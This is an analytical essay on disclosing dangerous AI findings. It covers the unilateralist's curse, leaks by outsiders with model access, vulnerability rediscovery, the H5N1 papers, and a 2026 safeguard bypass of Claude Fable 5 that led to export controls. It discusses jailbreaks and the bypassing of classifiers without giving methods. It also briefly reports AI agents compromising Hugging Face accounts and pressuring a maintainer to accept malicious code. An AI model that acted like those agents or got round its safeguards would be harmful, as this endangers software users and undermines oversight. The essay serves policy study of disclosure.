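One option is for researchers to talk before any of them discloses. People who share their evidence may come to agree. But when the information is dangerous, they may disagree about whether to share it at all, as Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge. Two researchers who have found the same jailbreak may also not know about each other.

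People can also correct their own estimates without talking to anyone. A researcher's decision to publish makes a difference only if everyone else holds back, so the researcher should ask what publishing would be worth if all the others had judged it harmful. Sensible bidders at an auction bid below their own estimates for the same reason. In one example, where true values are scattered evenly around zero and errors are as large as that scatter, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two people should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. If publishing is really worth −1, that rule cuts the chance that at least one of four publishes from about 50% to about 9%. The rule also requires a guess at how many others have the finding, and Bostrom and colleagues doubt that most people could do the calculation. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*,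 a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that people wrongly treat the unilateralist's curse as applying to agents of every kind.

Or people can keep their own opinions and let the group decide. Almost any rule that produces a single decision helps, even an arbitrary one such as letting the tallest person choose. A majority vote is better. In the example above, five researchers voting on a publication worth −1 would approve it about 3% of the time. If each acted alone, at least one would publish it about 58% of the time. Where a vote is impossible, a researcher can try to imagine how it would go and follow that result.

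Existing institutions can do the same job. After two studies in the early 2000s that some people thought would help makers of biological weapons, the editors of a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for such risks. In 1974, American microbiologists paused their work on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together, and scientists agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar Conference the following year. The clearinghouse that O'Brien and colleagues proposed for AI findings could serve a similar purpose, if researchers were willing to defer to it.

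### When silence is the shared mistake

By the same arithmetic, if publishing is truly worth +1 and each of five people has a veto, at least one will wrongly use it about 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues call this spoiling and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example. A report that needs approval from an evaluator, a developer and a government agency could be wrongly blocked in the same way.

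A majority can also be wrong. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how hopeless the US military position in Vietnam was. Most colleagues with the same clearance presumably thought a leak would do harm, so he would have kept quiet if he had followed an imagined vote among them. Bostrom and colleagues raise this case against their own principle. They reply that people may remember successful unilateral acts better than unsuccessful ones, and that the imagined vote could include outsiders, who might have voted for the leak. They also concede that the unilateralist's curse may have done good overall by offsetting other pressures that made people too deferential.

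*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong post, addresses that last concession. It argues that those pressures still exist, including loyalty to friends, lawsuits and the loss of funding or promotion, and that a general principle of conformity would only add to them.

This objection seems strongest for invited evaluators, who have signed a contract and may hope for another. Telling them to be more hesitant could easily make them too hesitant. The original warning applies better to an uninvited researcher with an anonymous account, who faces fewer of these pressures and can win attention by posting a jailbreak. The case for voting also depends on people making independent mistakes. A reader noted beneath the post that if most people take their opinion from the same guru, their majority is really one opinion. Evaluators who all depend on a few developers for access may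 have a milder form of this problem.

Outsiders recently made public something that might otherwise have stayed unknown. The Straits Times' *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports that Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, an independent researcher, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had compromised two Hugging Face accounts and probed the site as early as 13 May 2026, two months before the July breach. OpenAI says it had already disclosed the 13 May event, though researchers who saw the evidence thought the activity went beyond what the company had described. OpenAI acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had reported them publicly. The case shows that waiting for the people closest to a problem to speak can leave a dangerous gap in what others know. It doesn't show that a group of people wrongly agreed to stay silent, and OpenAI may simply have missed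 the signs.

Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepts the argument but thinks that institutions often handle the problem already. For example, a researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should probably pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He thinks the curse deserves more attention where nothing later will catch the mistake, as with rare catastrophes, poorly regulated fields and new technologies. He expected future AI to combine all three. By this reasoning, disclosing a jailbreak that the developer can block within a day needs less caution than disclosing a pathogen design, which nobody can withdraw once it is public.

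### Are employees the right baseline?

All these figures assume that nobody has access at first, but a developer's own employees already do. A commenter on *Model access for third-parties*, a 2026 post that calls for outside safety researchers to have roughly the access employees have, argues that a company could let outsiders in without increasing the actual risk much if they were far fewer than the employees with access, say a fifth as many. The commenter applies this even to fine-tuning tools, while accepting that these can leak trade secrets and allow misuse.

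If outsiders and employees are equally likely to leak, each added outsider raises the risk only slightly. Suppose 1,000 employees each have a one in 10,000 chance of leaking something serious each year. The chance of at least one leak is 9.5%. Adding 200 outsiders raises it to 11.3%. Adding only six, the size of METR's team at Anthropic, would raise it by about 0.05 percentage points.

A company that refuses all outside access can still leak information through its employees' mistakes. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) recounts that Fortune first learned Mythos existed because a security lapse had left details of it in a publicly accessible database.

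The assumption of equal odds is weaker for dual-use findings, because testers spend nearly all their working time trying to break the company's safeguards, unlike most employees, and many expect to publish something. If an employee has a 1% chance of finding a given flaw, and a 1% chance of publishing it early once it is found, then the outside researcher in the toy model, with chances of 10% and 5%, is 50 times as likely to do both. Twenty such researchers would add as much disclosure risk as 1,000 employees, so headcount alone is a poor guide to the risk. They would also contribute as many discoveries as 200 employees, which is the reason for inviting them.

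An outsider who studies how a classifier fails should be compared with the employees who know how it fails, who may be a small team. Developers already seem to restrict some kinds of access more than others. Another commenter on the post recalls that outsiders could get GPT-4's base model fairly easily, but that developers were much less willing to share helpful-only versions.

Outsiders aren't always fewer than employees. Project Glasswing had grown to roughly 200 organisations in 15 countries by late May 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, which credits the figure to CyberScoop. Comparing outsiders with employees is a good argument for admitting six evaluators to an office, but it has little bearing on a programme of that size, where the people with access could well outnumber the developer's staff.

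The commenter also predicts that companies will want to rely less on trusting their employees and more on systems that stay safe even if an adversary gets an employee's access. If that happens, giving outsiders access will take less extra work, because much of the protection it requires will already exist.

### Has outside access led to leaks?

In the best-documented case, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person. That person also supplied screenshots and a live demonstration, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026). The group reportedly got in using information from an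 earlier breach at another company and the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models.

The group had reportedly used Mythos regularly ever since, though not for cyberattacks. SiliconANGLE adds that the group may have avoided them to escape detection, so its restraint is weak evidence of what the next group would do. The source also claimed that the group could reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

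Anthropic has confirmed less than this. It said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a vendor's environment, and had found no breach beyond the vendor and no compromise of its own systems, according to CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*. The company does not appear to have published the outcome of its investigation.

David Lindner, security chief at the firm Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He reasoned that Anthropic had given the model to about 40 companies, so thousands of people probably had access, and each addition made a leak more likely. The arithmetic is sound, since if 2,000 people each have a one in 1,000 chance of letting the wrong person in, the chance that at least one of them does is about 86%. But it doesn't fit this case very well. The group got in on the first day, reportedly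 through a contractor rather than one of those companies. One badly protected account would have been enough, even if Glasswing had no other members. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but the only evidence he offered was the forum's success.

This case also differs from the disclosures that the toy model describes, because the group gained access to a model and nobody is known to have published a flaw or a jailbreak as a result. Access of this kind can leak even if no tester ever finds a flaw, so the risk grows with the number of accounts.

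Another Mythos story from June came from Senator Mark Warner, who repeated what a general had told him in a private briefing. According to IBTimes UK, the general said that Mythos broke into almost all of the National Security Agency's classified systems within hours during an authorised test. Online posts claiming that the model had breached these systems were partly false, because no outsider had broken in. If the general's account is accurate, Warner's remark was itself a dual-use disclosure, since it revealed what the model could do against well-defended networks. Warner was two steps away from the people who ran the test, and a count of those testers would not have included him.

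Accidents during outside tests are a separate problem from disclosure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four break-ins by Claude models, none of which involved a researcher revealing a finding.

That leaves one reported case of abused access, which Anthropic has only partly confirmed, and no confirmed case in which an invited evaluator leaked a jailbreak or a hazardous output. Charnock and colleagues call leaks by third parties unlikely. The record is consistent with that but supports it only weakly, because neither a developer nor an evaluator has much reason to announce a leak that nobody else has noticed.

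The number of people with access is often secret as well. In the comments on *Model access for third-parties*, someone who works at METR says that, to their knowledge, METR has not publicly stated its actual levels of access, except for models whose evaluations it has published. Another commenter thinks secrecy may be wise, since an evaluator known to have special access becomes a target for hackers and spies. But nobody can estimate d, even from a complete list of leaks, without knowing how many outsiders have had access and for how long.

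## When does publishing a finding help attackers more than defenders?

In the toy model, every early disclosure was a loss. In practice, a disclosure also reaches defenders, who sometimes gain more from it than attackers do. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out what determines which side gains more. It considers only the effect on deliberate misuse and leaves out the other benefits of open research, such as economic growth and scientific progress, so a finding that helps attackers more than defenders could still be worth publishing.

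### What each side knows and can use

A publication gives attackers little if they would have had the knowledge anyway, by discovering it themselves or getting it from other attackers. Researchers sometimes also justify publishing by saying that another group will soon publish the same result, an argument every group could make about the others. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

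Attackers must also be able to use what they read. Some papers contain everything needed to cause harm, while others are useful only to readers with money and further expertise. The people who gain most are therefore in a "Goldilocks zone", skilled enough to apply the finding but not to make it themselves. A ready-made attack program extends the zone to people with very little skill. If only a few of the world's best scientists could have had the insight, the zone also includes expert attackers, who would otherwise have missed it.

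Understanding a danger may not be enough for defenders to stop it. An effective fix has to be possible, someone has to work on it, and it has to reach the people at risk. The owner of a website can change its code for everyone at once, but locks are harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a flaw in the master-key systems used in offices and hotels, and the only complete remedy was to replace each system. Locksmiths called him irresponsible, but he came from computer security, where publishing a flaw is normal and a repair is usually possible.

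Some knowledge favours attackers even if both sides have it. For example, the design of a uranium centrifuge helps a country build a nuclear bomb but doesn't help other countries defend against one.

### Why AI findings might differ from software bugs

Under these tests, the case for publishing software flaws is fairly strong. Vendors can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding such flaws on their own. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this made it reasonable to publish software flaws, at least after the vendor has had time to prepare a patch. They worried that AI researchers were applying this conclusion to their own field without checking whether the same conditions held.

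In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text-generating model, but held back the weights of the larger versions because people might use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from computer security. Richard Socher, the chief scientist at Salesforce, argued that researchers needed access to such tools to guard against their misuse. Two master's students at Brown University published their own version of GPT-2 to show that a determined attacker could do the same. One of them objected to OpenAI's delay of several months, pointing out that security researchers often wait only about a month.

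But OpenAI had no patch to prepare in those months. Shevlane and Dafoe expected AI misuse to exploit people's habits more often than flaws in code. Criminals had recently used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone, which worked because people recognise each other by voice, a habit they don't want to give up. Programs that detect AI output are a partial defence, but attackers can learn to evade them, and catching fake voices might require surveillance of ordinary calls. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would make misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does.

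Their reasoning has held up better than their generalisation about AI. Some of the most worrying AI findings of 2026 were software flaws, and Mozilla could patch the 271 that Mythos Preview found in Firefox like any others. Developers also run many of their most capable models on their own servers, behind filters they can change, so a jailbreak of one of these models is a flaw in something the developer controls. That was not true of a copy of GPT-2 on someone else's computer.

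Their worry about human targets looks well founded, though. In AISI's July tests, the Mythos 5 agent that pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code exploited the trust that open-source projects rely on, and the maintainer's judgement was the defence that worked.

Jailbreaks are also harder to eliminate than ordinary bugs, such as those patched in Firefox, because a blocked jailbreak may work again once it is reworded. AISI has gotten past safeguards every time it has tested them, which suggests that developers can block particular jailbreaks without removing the underlying weakness.

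### What publication does to patches and attacks

In the 1990s, some security researchers grew tired of waiting for vendors to fix flaws and began posting the full details on public mailing lists. They hoped the publicity would force vendors to fix them.

Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested whether disclosing a flaw makes vendors patch it sooner. They used records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a centre that receives reports of flaws and coordinates with vendors. Disclosure made vendors 137% more likely to patch, and instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors patched severe flaws faster than minor ones, and open-source vendors patched faster than closed-source ones.

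Vendors responded faster to flaws that CERT/CC had handled. Arora and colleagues suggest this was because the centre had better lines of communication with vendors and because vendors valued its analysis. If so, a trusted intermediary can speed up repairs without publishing anything. But the centre may also have handled more of the flaws vendors would have taken seriously anyway.

The threat of publication can also put pressure on vendors. *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* models a public-interest body that sets how long a vendor has before publication, which indirectly affects how quickly and how well the vendor fixes the flaw.

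Attackers also respond to publication. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws that researchers disclosed in full with attacks on those disclosed through limited channels. After full disclosure, the risk of a first attack was higher, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets. According to a Temple University course summary, apparently of the same study, the total volume of attacks did not change, but attackers used the flaws earlier and more intensively, then stopped sooner.

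The harm can change even if the total number of attacks doesn't, because early attacks are more likely to hit people who have had no chance to install a patch. A patch that arrives 29 days sooner also doesn't help someone attacked in the first week.

### How often someone else finds the same flaw

Keeping a flaw secret protects people only until attackers find it themselves. If attackers are certain to find it next week, keeping it secret for a month protects users for a week at most and leaves them unwarned. But if nobody else would find it for ten years, publishing it before there is a patch tells attackers about a flaw they would not otherwise have known about. The value of secrecy therefore depends on the rediscovery rate, the share of flaws that a second party finds independently within a given time. Rediscovery also affects the value of an outsider's report. *The Benefits of Vulnerability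 Discovery and Bug Bounty Programs* (2023), a study of Chromium and Firefox, points out that a report is worth more if an attacker would probably have found the flaw before the company's own experts could find and patch it.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) estimated the rediscovery rate from 2,679 flaws, almost all of high or critical severity, in the records of four open-source projects. It counted a flaw as rediscovered if two different parties had reported it, one of which could be the vendor's own security team. The overall rate was 12.7%. It was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android, but only 3.5% for the encryption library OpenSSL, which had just 57 flaws in the sample. Android had 287 recorded flaws of this severity in 2016. Other people would have found about 17 of them at a rediscovery rate of 6%, and about 63 at 21.9%.

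The RAND Corporation, a research institute, published a much lower estimate the same year. It checked how many of the 207 zero-days in a private collection had become publicly known. According to CyberScoop, the average zero-day lasted 6.9 years, and only 40% had become public after 14 years.

| Flaws | Found again within a month | Within three months | Within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Android | 13.9% | 20.2% | 21.9% |
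| Chrome | 6.9% | 9.5% | 10.2% |
| RAND's private collection | not given | 0.87% | 5.7% |

The two studies looked at different kinds of flaw. RAND thought its collection resembled what a sophisticated state might keep for its own use, so those flaws may have been harder to find than the ones people reported to Google and Mozilla. RAND also had accurate dates for only about 127 of the flaws in its collection.

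Neither study observed the most important group, hostile agencies that find a flaw and tell nobody. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes that critics of secrecy worry about these agencies, whereas RAND measured how often flaws became public. The Harvard data include only people who reported what they found.

Herr and colleagues believe their figures are probably too low. Once a patch is public, a second finder has little reason to report the flaw, and some projects don't record duplicates. OpenSSL's records credit only one finder for Heartbleed, a flaw that two teams discovered within days of each other in 2014 after it had gone unnoticed for years. But some errors made the figures too high. The first version of the paper counted duplicates that Google's automatic testing system had created, and corrections to the data lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage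 points.

A rough calculation favors silence over publication at either of these rates. Suppose a vendor needs 90 days to patch a flaw quietly. If publication speeds this up by 29 days, as in the study of vendors' patching, attackers have 61 days to use the flaw before the patch. If the finder stays silent, there is a 20.2% chance at the Android rate that someone else finds it within the 90 days. The expected exposure is at most 18 days (20.2% of 90), and less in practice because few people would find it on the first day. At RAND's rate, it is less than one day.

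The answer changes if the vendor will never patch the flaw without publicity, because the expected exposure under silence then keeps growing. That exposure takes roughly ten months to exceed 61 days at the Android rate, or nearly two and a half years at RAND's. A private report with a firm deadline avoids both problems. The calculation overstates the danger of waiting by treating every second finder as an attacker, and it overstates the harm of publishing by ignoring anything users could do to protect themselves before a patch.

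A secret can also leak without anyone rediscovering it. A group called the Shadow Brokers released hacking tools stolen from the US National Security Agency, and the WannaCry worm later exploited one of the flaws the agency had kept secret.

AI has probably raised rediscovery rates since 2017. Herr and colleagues observed that when a search tool is widely available, attackers are more likely to use it too. Few people could repeat Mozilla's search while Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected organisations. Once everyone has access to an equally capable model, many people could find the same flaws within days of each other, and a 90-day embargo may be too long.

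### When there may be no fix: the H5N1 papers

Secrecy has a different purpose in biology, where there may be no patch to wait for. HIV, for example, still has no vaccine. In 2011 the philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "information hazard" for the risk that spreading true information could cause harm or help someone cause it. A dispute over bird flu that year became a well-known test of how to handle such a risk.

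Two teams, one led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and the other by Yoshihiro Kawaoka, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which stand in for people in flu research. The natural virus had killed about 60% of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. The teams wanted to know whether it could evolve to do so easily.

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel of outside experts, whether journals should publish the two papers. Its members deliberated for more than five weeks, over hundreds of emails and more than 24 hours of conference calls, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*. In November 2011 they unanimously recommended that the journals publish the conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone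 repeat the experiments. They explained that the potential harm of publishing in full exceeded the benefits, according to the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). In January 2012 flu researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days while the discussion continued.

The following month, the World Health Organization brought together 22 people, including some who had worked on the research and others from countries where the virus was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions and concluded that redaction would not work for these papers. The methods were not new, so a knowledgeable scientist could work out what was missing. Public health laboratories needed the details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses, but nobody had a secure way to send them to so many places.

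At the end of March the American board considered revised versions of the papers and reversed its advice. Wren (2012) reports that the members voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after some clarifications. Scientific American's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports that officials had by then ruled out redaction as too difficult, leaving a choice between full publication and none. Michael Osterholm, a board member, objected that this only postponed the problem, because he had heard that Fouchier already had a further result that could raise the same issues. Kawaoka told Scientific American in *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* that he thought the board had come to better understand the work's value for public health.

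The virus was as dangerous in March as it had been in November, but the papers had changed. The experts now had reason to think that secrecy would protect people less and that the details would help defenders more. Shevlane and Dafoe later set out both considerations. A third of the board still opposed publishing Fouchier's paper. When a decision is this close, the unilateralist's curse is a serious danger.

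### Which AI findings can be repaired?

A jailbreak of a model that runs only on its developer's servers resembles a flaw in a website. The developer can protect everyone by changing a filter once, without anyone installing an update. If it keeps suitable records, it can also search them for signs that someone has already used the jailbreak, which is better than guessing from average rediscovery rates. A short embargo therefore has little downside and may prevent a lot of harm.

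After a developer fixes a jailbreak, the exact prompt should be of little use to attackers, but the general method may still work in another form. A paper that explains why the prompt worked can therefore be more dangerous than the prompt itself. Fixes can also have side effects, as when an early version of Anthropic's filters refused too many harmless requests. A developer might prefer to leave an obscure jailbreak open for a while rather than frustrate its customers, and a publication deadline is most useful when the developer has such a reason to delay.

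Open-weight models are different because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Even if the developer releases a safer version, an attacker can keep the old one, so a jailbreak may work for as long as anyone wants to use it.

An attacker who has a model's weights doesn't necessarily need a jailbreak prompt. Che and colleagues found that altering a model's internals can recover knowledge that prompts don't reach, so a published prompt would add little for someone able to do that. It would matter more to people who can paste a prompt but can't alter a model, who are probably a much larger group.

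An embargo on a jailbreak for an open-weight model is useful only if someone uses the time to reduce the risk. The developer might postpone releasing the weights of its next model, or defenders might strengthen whatever the capability threatens. For instance, if the model is good at finding software flaws, maintainers could use it to find and patch flaws in their own software before attackers find them. The best time for an outside test is before the weights are public, when the developer can still decide not to release them.

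If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, each company has to make its own fix. If five companies each have an independent 90% chance of finishing within a month, the chance that all five finish in that time is only 59%. Publishing as soon as the first company is ready exposes the other four to attack, but waiting for the slowest may take a long time, and any of the five could leak the report in the meantime. Even a paper that names only one of the models is a risk, because attackers will try the same jailbreak on the rest.

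If one of the five models has open weights, a complete repair may be impossible. It would then make sense to end the embargo once the companies with hosted models have fixed theirs, unless defenders need more time. Waiting for the open-weight model would keep the finding from other researchers without making its downloaded copies any safer.

Bare evidence that a capability exists can't be patched either, but it helps attackers much less. Bunker builders don't need to know how to enrich uranium, but Shevlane and Dafoe note that it helps them to know the size of the explosions and the threat of fallout. Similarly, software maintainers could prepare for models like Mythos Preview without knowing how to bypass Claude's safeguards.

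The biosecurity board wanted a similar division when it first recommended publishing the flu results without the methods. Withholding the methods was difficult because other scientists already knew them. Anthropic was in a better position in April 2026 because the method was largely the model itself, and the company could restrict access to it. This advantage lasts only until someone else builds or steals a comparable model.

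Evidence that a capability exists can still help attackers decide where to look. Herr and colleagues describe how, if well-known researchers found a series of vulnerabilities in Microsoft's malware scanner, anyone watching would suspect it contained more. Anthropic's announcement about Mythos Preview could have the same effect on a much larger scale. Governments with strong cyber agencies may already have suspected what such a model could do. Criminals who could afford to use one, but until then had no reason to think it would work, probably learned more from the announcement.

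### Openness and delay

People who favour prompt publication are often realistic about companies. A company can give a private report low priority, and its customers can't complain about a flaw they don't know about. Publication also brings in people who might find a better fix, and it warns users, who could protect themselves until the flaw is fixed by turning off a feature or disconnecting a machine. If an AI agent can act on a user's accounts, such a warning could help the user more than a patch a month later.

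The case for delaying publication is based on evidence that other people rarely found the same software flaws in the first few months, and that attackers acted quickly after full disclosure. The case is strongest when a repair is under way. It is weaker if the developer has stopped working on the problem, attackers are already using the flaw, or a widely available model can find it again. A researcher who agrees to wait should therefore be free to publish sooner if any of these three happens, though perhaps only a warning without the method.

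A publication deadline makes little sense for a pathogen design that has no vaccine, because publishing would be as dangerous at the deadline as on the first day. The researcher would face the choice the biosecurity board faced in March 2012, with the added difficulty that an AI model might be able to produce the same design for someone else.

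## What happened after Amazon researchers reported a flaw in Claude Fable 5?

In June 2026, Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had just released. They did not publish the method, but within days every user had lost access to the model. This was the first time the US government had used export controls to halt a commercial AI model already in public use, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026).

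### From launch to suspension

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It gave Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small number of Project Glasswing partners for defensive security work. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests, and deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless as well.

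According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours in total attacking the safeguards before the launch. None of them found a universal jailbreak, though Anthropic warned at the launch that somebody probably would eventually.

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the name Pliny the Liberator made the first public claim of a jailbreak, posting screenshots and claiming to have obtained useful information about cybersecurity, explosives and other sensitive subjects from the model. Anthropic disputed this, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. The company said that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. It added that the separate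 classifiers still worked even if someone talked the model out of a refusal. Anthropic was judging its own product, but the government is not known to have acted on the jailbreaker's claim.

Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 in the same week and found that a request for ordinary defensive coding work led the model to identify vulnerabilities. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Amazon promptly told Anthropic, according to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026). It isn't clear why Amazon was testing the model. Nolan notes that one unnamed source told Politico the government had asked for Amazon's feedback, but Amazon says it doesn't share details of such discussions.

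On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the bypass to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to raise it with the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and he did the same day. Herrera and Nolan report that Jassy also told Bessent he was worried about the cyber capabilities of all leading models, including those of other companies. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*.

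On Friday 12 June, the government called Anthropic at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, a source at the company told Axios. Anthropic left them up. At 5:21 p.m. it received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick barring it from giving any foreign national access to either model without government approval. The letter did not explain the security concern in any detail. US export rules count sharing controlled technology with a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationalities, and by 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

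The government's order affected the National Security Agency, which had been using Mythos, according to Nextgov's *US to lift export controls on key Anthropic models* (2026). The order was a response to an outside test, but it also shut out AISI, an outside tester, as thezvi points out in the blog post *The Once And Future Fable #3*.

Anthropic's technical staff went to Washington that weekend, but the talks were at an impasse by Tuesday 16 June. On 26 June the government let around 100 organisations use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. He reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement.

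### Did Anthropic refuse to act?

David Sacks, a White House technology adviser, gave the administration's account on Saturday 13 June. He wrote that the government had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks said the government then imposed the controls "reluctantly" and wanted to lift them as soon as Anthropic fixed the flaw.

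A source close to Anthropic said the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. The two sides also disagreed about whether Amodei had been reachable. An official claimed Anthropic had said he was at a wellness retreat, while the source denied there was a retreat and said the company's executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes.

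The evidence supports Sacks's claim about withdrawal. Fable 5 was still online hours after the deadline, and Anthropic was arguing that the bypass was too minor to justify a recall. The claim that Anthropic refused to repair the flaw rests on the word of Sacks and unnamed officials. Anthropic could hardly have trained and tested a new classifier in 90 minutes. If officials gave no details, its staff also had to guess which flaw the government meant, although they already had Amazon's report and guessed correctly.

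A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had moved to fix the problem or pause access instead of "dismissing as isolated" what Amazon had found. But Jassy spoke to the White House only two days after Fable 5's public release, so Anthropic had at most that long to act on Amazon's report. Security researchers commonly give a vendor 90 days to fix a software flaw.

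It is also uncertain how much the bypass influenced the decision. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. By then, Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of Mythos users that the government had approved, and officials suspected that one of them, a South Korean telecoms firm, had ties to China. Semafor reported that the White House also suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos, but Anthropic said officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak.

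The company was also suing the Pentagon, which had labelled it a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military uses of its models. Sacks denied any connection. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He also said that no other agencies had conducted a review, because the rules did not require one. Amazon's report may have given officials an occasion to issue an order that some of them already wanted.

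### How much did the bypass help an attacker?

Sacks argued that a bypass that lets people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Fox Business, citing administration officials, reported that the bypass had unlocked the full cyber capabilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, Mythos 5. This was possible in principle because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model, so a broad enough jailbreak of Fable 5 would produce something close to Mythos 5.

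Anthropic replied by comparing Fable 5's results with what other models could do. It found that several less capable models, including GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All of the models it tested, at least eight, could reproduce the one exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smallest. On those results, what Amazon had obtained from Fable 5 added almost nothing to what people could already do with other models.

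But Anthropic's comparison doesn't show whether the same bypass would have released Mythos-level skill on harder software. The software in Amazon's test contained flaws that were already public or that the researchers had planted themselves, according to Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. An exercise that even Haiku 4.5 can do is too easy to separate weak models from strong ones.

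The blogger thezvi proposed a better test using real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not. One person would try to exploit the software with Fable 5 and the bypass, without knowing in advance where to look, while others tried with the two weaker models. If the first person did better, Fable 5 with the bypass would offer a real advantage over those models. Anthropic's public account of its testing includes no such comparison, although the company says the bypass exposed no ability unique to Mythos.

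Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief, thought the bypass was narrow. According to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026), he said nobody could give Fable 5 the whole Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and ask for all its security bugs, and that Amazon did not claim otherwise. He thought only the Mythos models could turn a demonstration into a fully autonomous attack.

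Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, had better evidence because she had read Amazon's paper. She created the Pentagon's first bug bounty and co-authored the international standards for disclosing vulnerabilities. In a post for her company, she concluded that the researchers had asked the model for exactly the help defenders need, and that this was "not a guardrail bypass".

Anthropic had sent Moussouris the paper and asked for her opinion. She told The Atlantic that the company was not paying her, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026). The invitation still matters because Anthropic chose who would see the paper and would have had less reason to welcome a public review that called the flaw serious. But Moussouris sits on an advisory committee of the Commerce Department, which issued the order, and being wrong could have hurt her professional reputation. The administration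 soon portrayed her as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), but that label has no bearing on whether she read the paper correctly.

Stamos also organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. It had more than 40 signatories by the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. According to SC Media, the signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers. They also wanted the government to give companies time to fix problems before it enforced anything, and to restrict models no more than public safety required, according to Defense One's *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* (2026).

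The number of signatures is weaker evidence about the severity of the bypass than it seems. Moussouris, who also signed, acknowledged that her colleagues had not yet read Amazon's paper, so they were relying on what a few people had told them. The signatories were much better placed to judge what defenders lose when a good model becomes unavailable, though many of them probably wanted to use it themselves.

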